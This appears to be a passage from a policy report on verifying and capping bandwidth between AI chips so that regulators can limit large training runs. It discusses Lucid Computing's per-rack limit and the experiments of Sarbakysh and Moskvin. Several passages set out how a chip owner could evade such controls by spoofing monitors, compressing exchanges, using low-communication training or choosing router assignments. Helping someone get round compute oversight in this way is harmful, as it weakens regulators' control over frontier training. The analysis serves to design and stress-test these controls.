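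All of these measurements describe a chip before it leaves the country. They do not show how many chips the buyer later connects, or how. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the conditions on H200 licences are difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines both kinds of rule. Its wiring rule sets the size of the pod, and its limit on outside traffic prevents several pods from working as one.

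O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips test for changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

An adjustable cap can limit the total bandwidth between chips instead of the number of chips. A regulator could raise the cap for an owner with permission to train larger models, so an attacker might try to raise it by sending the chips a forged instruction.

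A cap on the number of connected chips has to cover the whole group, because a cap of six neighbours per chip would permit an entire Ironwood pod. Even a group cap does little if several groups can share a job. Tang and Tran describe this problem for cloud computing, where monitoring would apply to customers above a certain scale. If customers could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, which would subject many more legitimate users to monitoring. A tight limit on traffic between pods makes such splitting less useful.

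O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a pod should be and how much outside traffic it should have.

### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a traffic limit on two servers joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two A100 GPUs without NVLink. Software on each server counted the bytes that passed between the two servers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and also ran models that generated text, images and video.

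| Work on the servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s (about 1 GB/s in one comparison) |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with peaks of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kB/s |

One proposal would limit communication to 1 MB/s. At that rate, one set of gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model, about 16 GB, would take over four hours to send. The proposal's monitoring system also raises an alert if more than 2 GB passes in an hour. Loading a model onto the GPUs breaks the limit, so the rule would need an exception. One option is to load models from a server that the verifier trusts, after checking that the owner has permission to run them.

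The 1 MB/s figure suits only a very small system. In one comparison, the servers handled one request every two seconds. The researchers estimate that a busy 72-GPU pod running DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB/s, so ordinary use would exceed the limit. A regulator would have to set a different limit for each size of pod, and probably for each type of work.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their monitor as "trivially spoofable". It runs on the owner's machines, so the owner can change what it reports. It also takes readings only every 15 seconds, so short bursts between readings can go unnoticed until the hourly alert goes off. A device that physically limits traffic avoids the problem of gaps between readings. The researchers mention a recent prototype by Amodo that uses network processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays.

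### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is the best-known way to train a model over slow connections. Each group of chips keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, often 100 to 500. The groups then exchange the total change in their parameters, average the changes and continue from the result.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to roughly 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a peak at least 150 times the proposed limit.

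An owner could remove these peaks by sending the data slowly, but at 1 MB/s, 100 GB takes 28 hours. The ordinary run would need about 1.4 hours to move its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. If the computation takes about that long, the limit would slow the DiLoCo run by a factor of 20. That is a serious obstacle, but much smaller than the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of what a reasonable limit would impose.

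Newer methods send even less. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* cites INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1's developers exchanged 8-bit numbers and reported about 400 times less communication than ordinary training on separate copies of a model. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges 4-bit numbers while the chips continue to compute. If the DiLoCo run in the experiment exchanged 16-bit numbers, switching to 4-bit ones would reduce the slowdown from 20-fold to 5-fold.

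Larger models are harder to train this way because the amount of data to send grows with the number of parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the changes to a trillion parameters take up 0.5 TB and would take almost six days to send at 1 MB/s. DiLoCo also requires each group to have enough memory for a full copy of the model and its optimiser state, the running averages that the training algorithm stores for each parameter. SWARM, another method, avoids this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. Its developers trained a model with about a billion parameters over connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

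### A limit of one gigabit per second for each rack

Lucid Computing, a verification company, has designed a traffic limit for full-size data centres but has not yet built it. Each 72-GPU GB200 rack would be a pod, limited to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is about 1.7 MB/s per GPU, less than 1/100,000 of what an H800 could send over NVLink. The company estimates that even a rack processing many images for users would need no more than 60 MB/s.

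A router would also assign each incoming request to a random rack, so that no rack could choose which other rack received its data. The racks could only answer requests, so web searches and other tools would have to run elsewhere.

Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would slow the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model at least 350 times. It describes this model as about ten times the size of current frontier models. Training it would take about 480 TB of memory, so the owner would have to divide its layers among at least 16 racks. The estimate then works as follows:

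1. Without the limit, the owner could train on 12,000 tokens per second for each rack in use.
2. Each token's data has to cross 15 boundaries between racks on the way forward and 15 on the way back. At 32 kilobytes per crossing, each rack would have to receive about 11.8 GB/s.
3. The limit allows 0.125 GB/s, which slows training about 94 times.
4. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that a particular message needs, so random routing raises the slowdown to about 1,500 times.
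5. If the owner can compress the data fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 375 times.

Anthropic's AI model Claude produced this analysis, and nobody has tested it against an attacker. The result depends heavily on step 4. If the owner could choose which racks each router served, they could put all the racks with the same layers behind one router. Every message would then reach a suitable rack, and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that an auditor assign racks to routers at random and reassign them periodically. The result depends just as much on the limit, because raising it to 10 gigabits per second would make every slowdown a tenth as large.

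The design gives much less protection against models that fit in one rack. Lucid Computing leaves them out of its estimate, but expects the limit and the router to prevent several racks from training such a model together efficiently. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose an owner uses DiLoCo to train a trillion-parameter model that activates 50 billion parameters per token. At 8 bytes per parameter, training takes 8 TB of memory, which fits in the 13.5 TB on a GB200 rack's GPUs. Exchanging 0.5 TB of changes at 125 MB/s takes 67 minutes. Under Lucid Computing's assumptions about computing speed, a rack could complete about 1,000 steps of 4 million tokens in that time. With an exchange every 500 steps, the limit would slow training only about twofold if the racks could compute while exchanging data. Random routing would not help much, because every rack needs the same averaged changes.

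### The proof that each rule needs

Proof that two chips are directly linked is most useful when a rule or contract requires that particular link. Enforcing a limit on how much chips can communicate requires evidence about every other channel they could use.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed for a model of chip | The chip is no faster than its declared specification | Laboratory tests before sale |
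| Required link between two chips | These two chips have that link | Timing and bandwidth tests, with genuine chips |
| Minimum capability | The chips can communicate at a certain speed | A bandwidth test, and a timing test if delay matters |
| Maximum number of linked chips | No undeclared link leaves the group | Inspections, seals and signed records of every port |
| Maximum capability between groups | No route out of a group exceeds the limit | A trusted limiter on every route, and inspections for hidden routes |

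A fixed set needs the evidence in the last two rows. An adjustable cap on numbers also needs attestation that each chip's firmware enforces the cap. For a cap on bandwidth, the chips could report their traffic using counters. H100 GPUs already count NVLink and PCIe traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so they would need protection before a verifier could rely on them.

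Limiters are easier to trust than counters on the chips, because they can be simple devices outside the owner's machines. Lucid Computing suggests that rival states could each build one and install the two in series, so that traffic would pass through both and neither state would have to trust the other's device. Inspectors would still have to check the servers for undeclared network equipment, including wireless parts.

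For a regulator concerned about large training runs, traffic between pods is therefore a better target than the links inside them. The regulator still has to control wiring, but mainly to keep pods small and ensure that no cable bypasses a limiter. Compliance would depend little on whether two particular chips in the same pod are directly linked.
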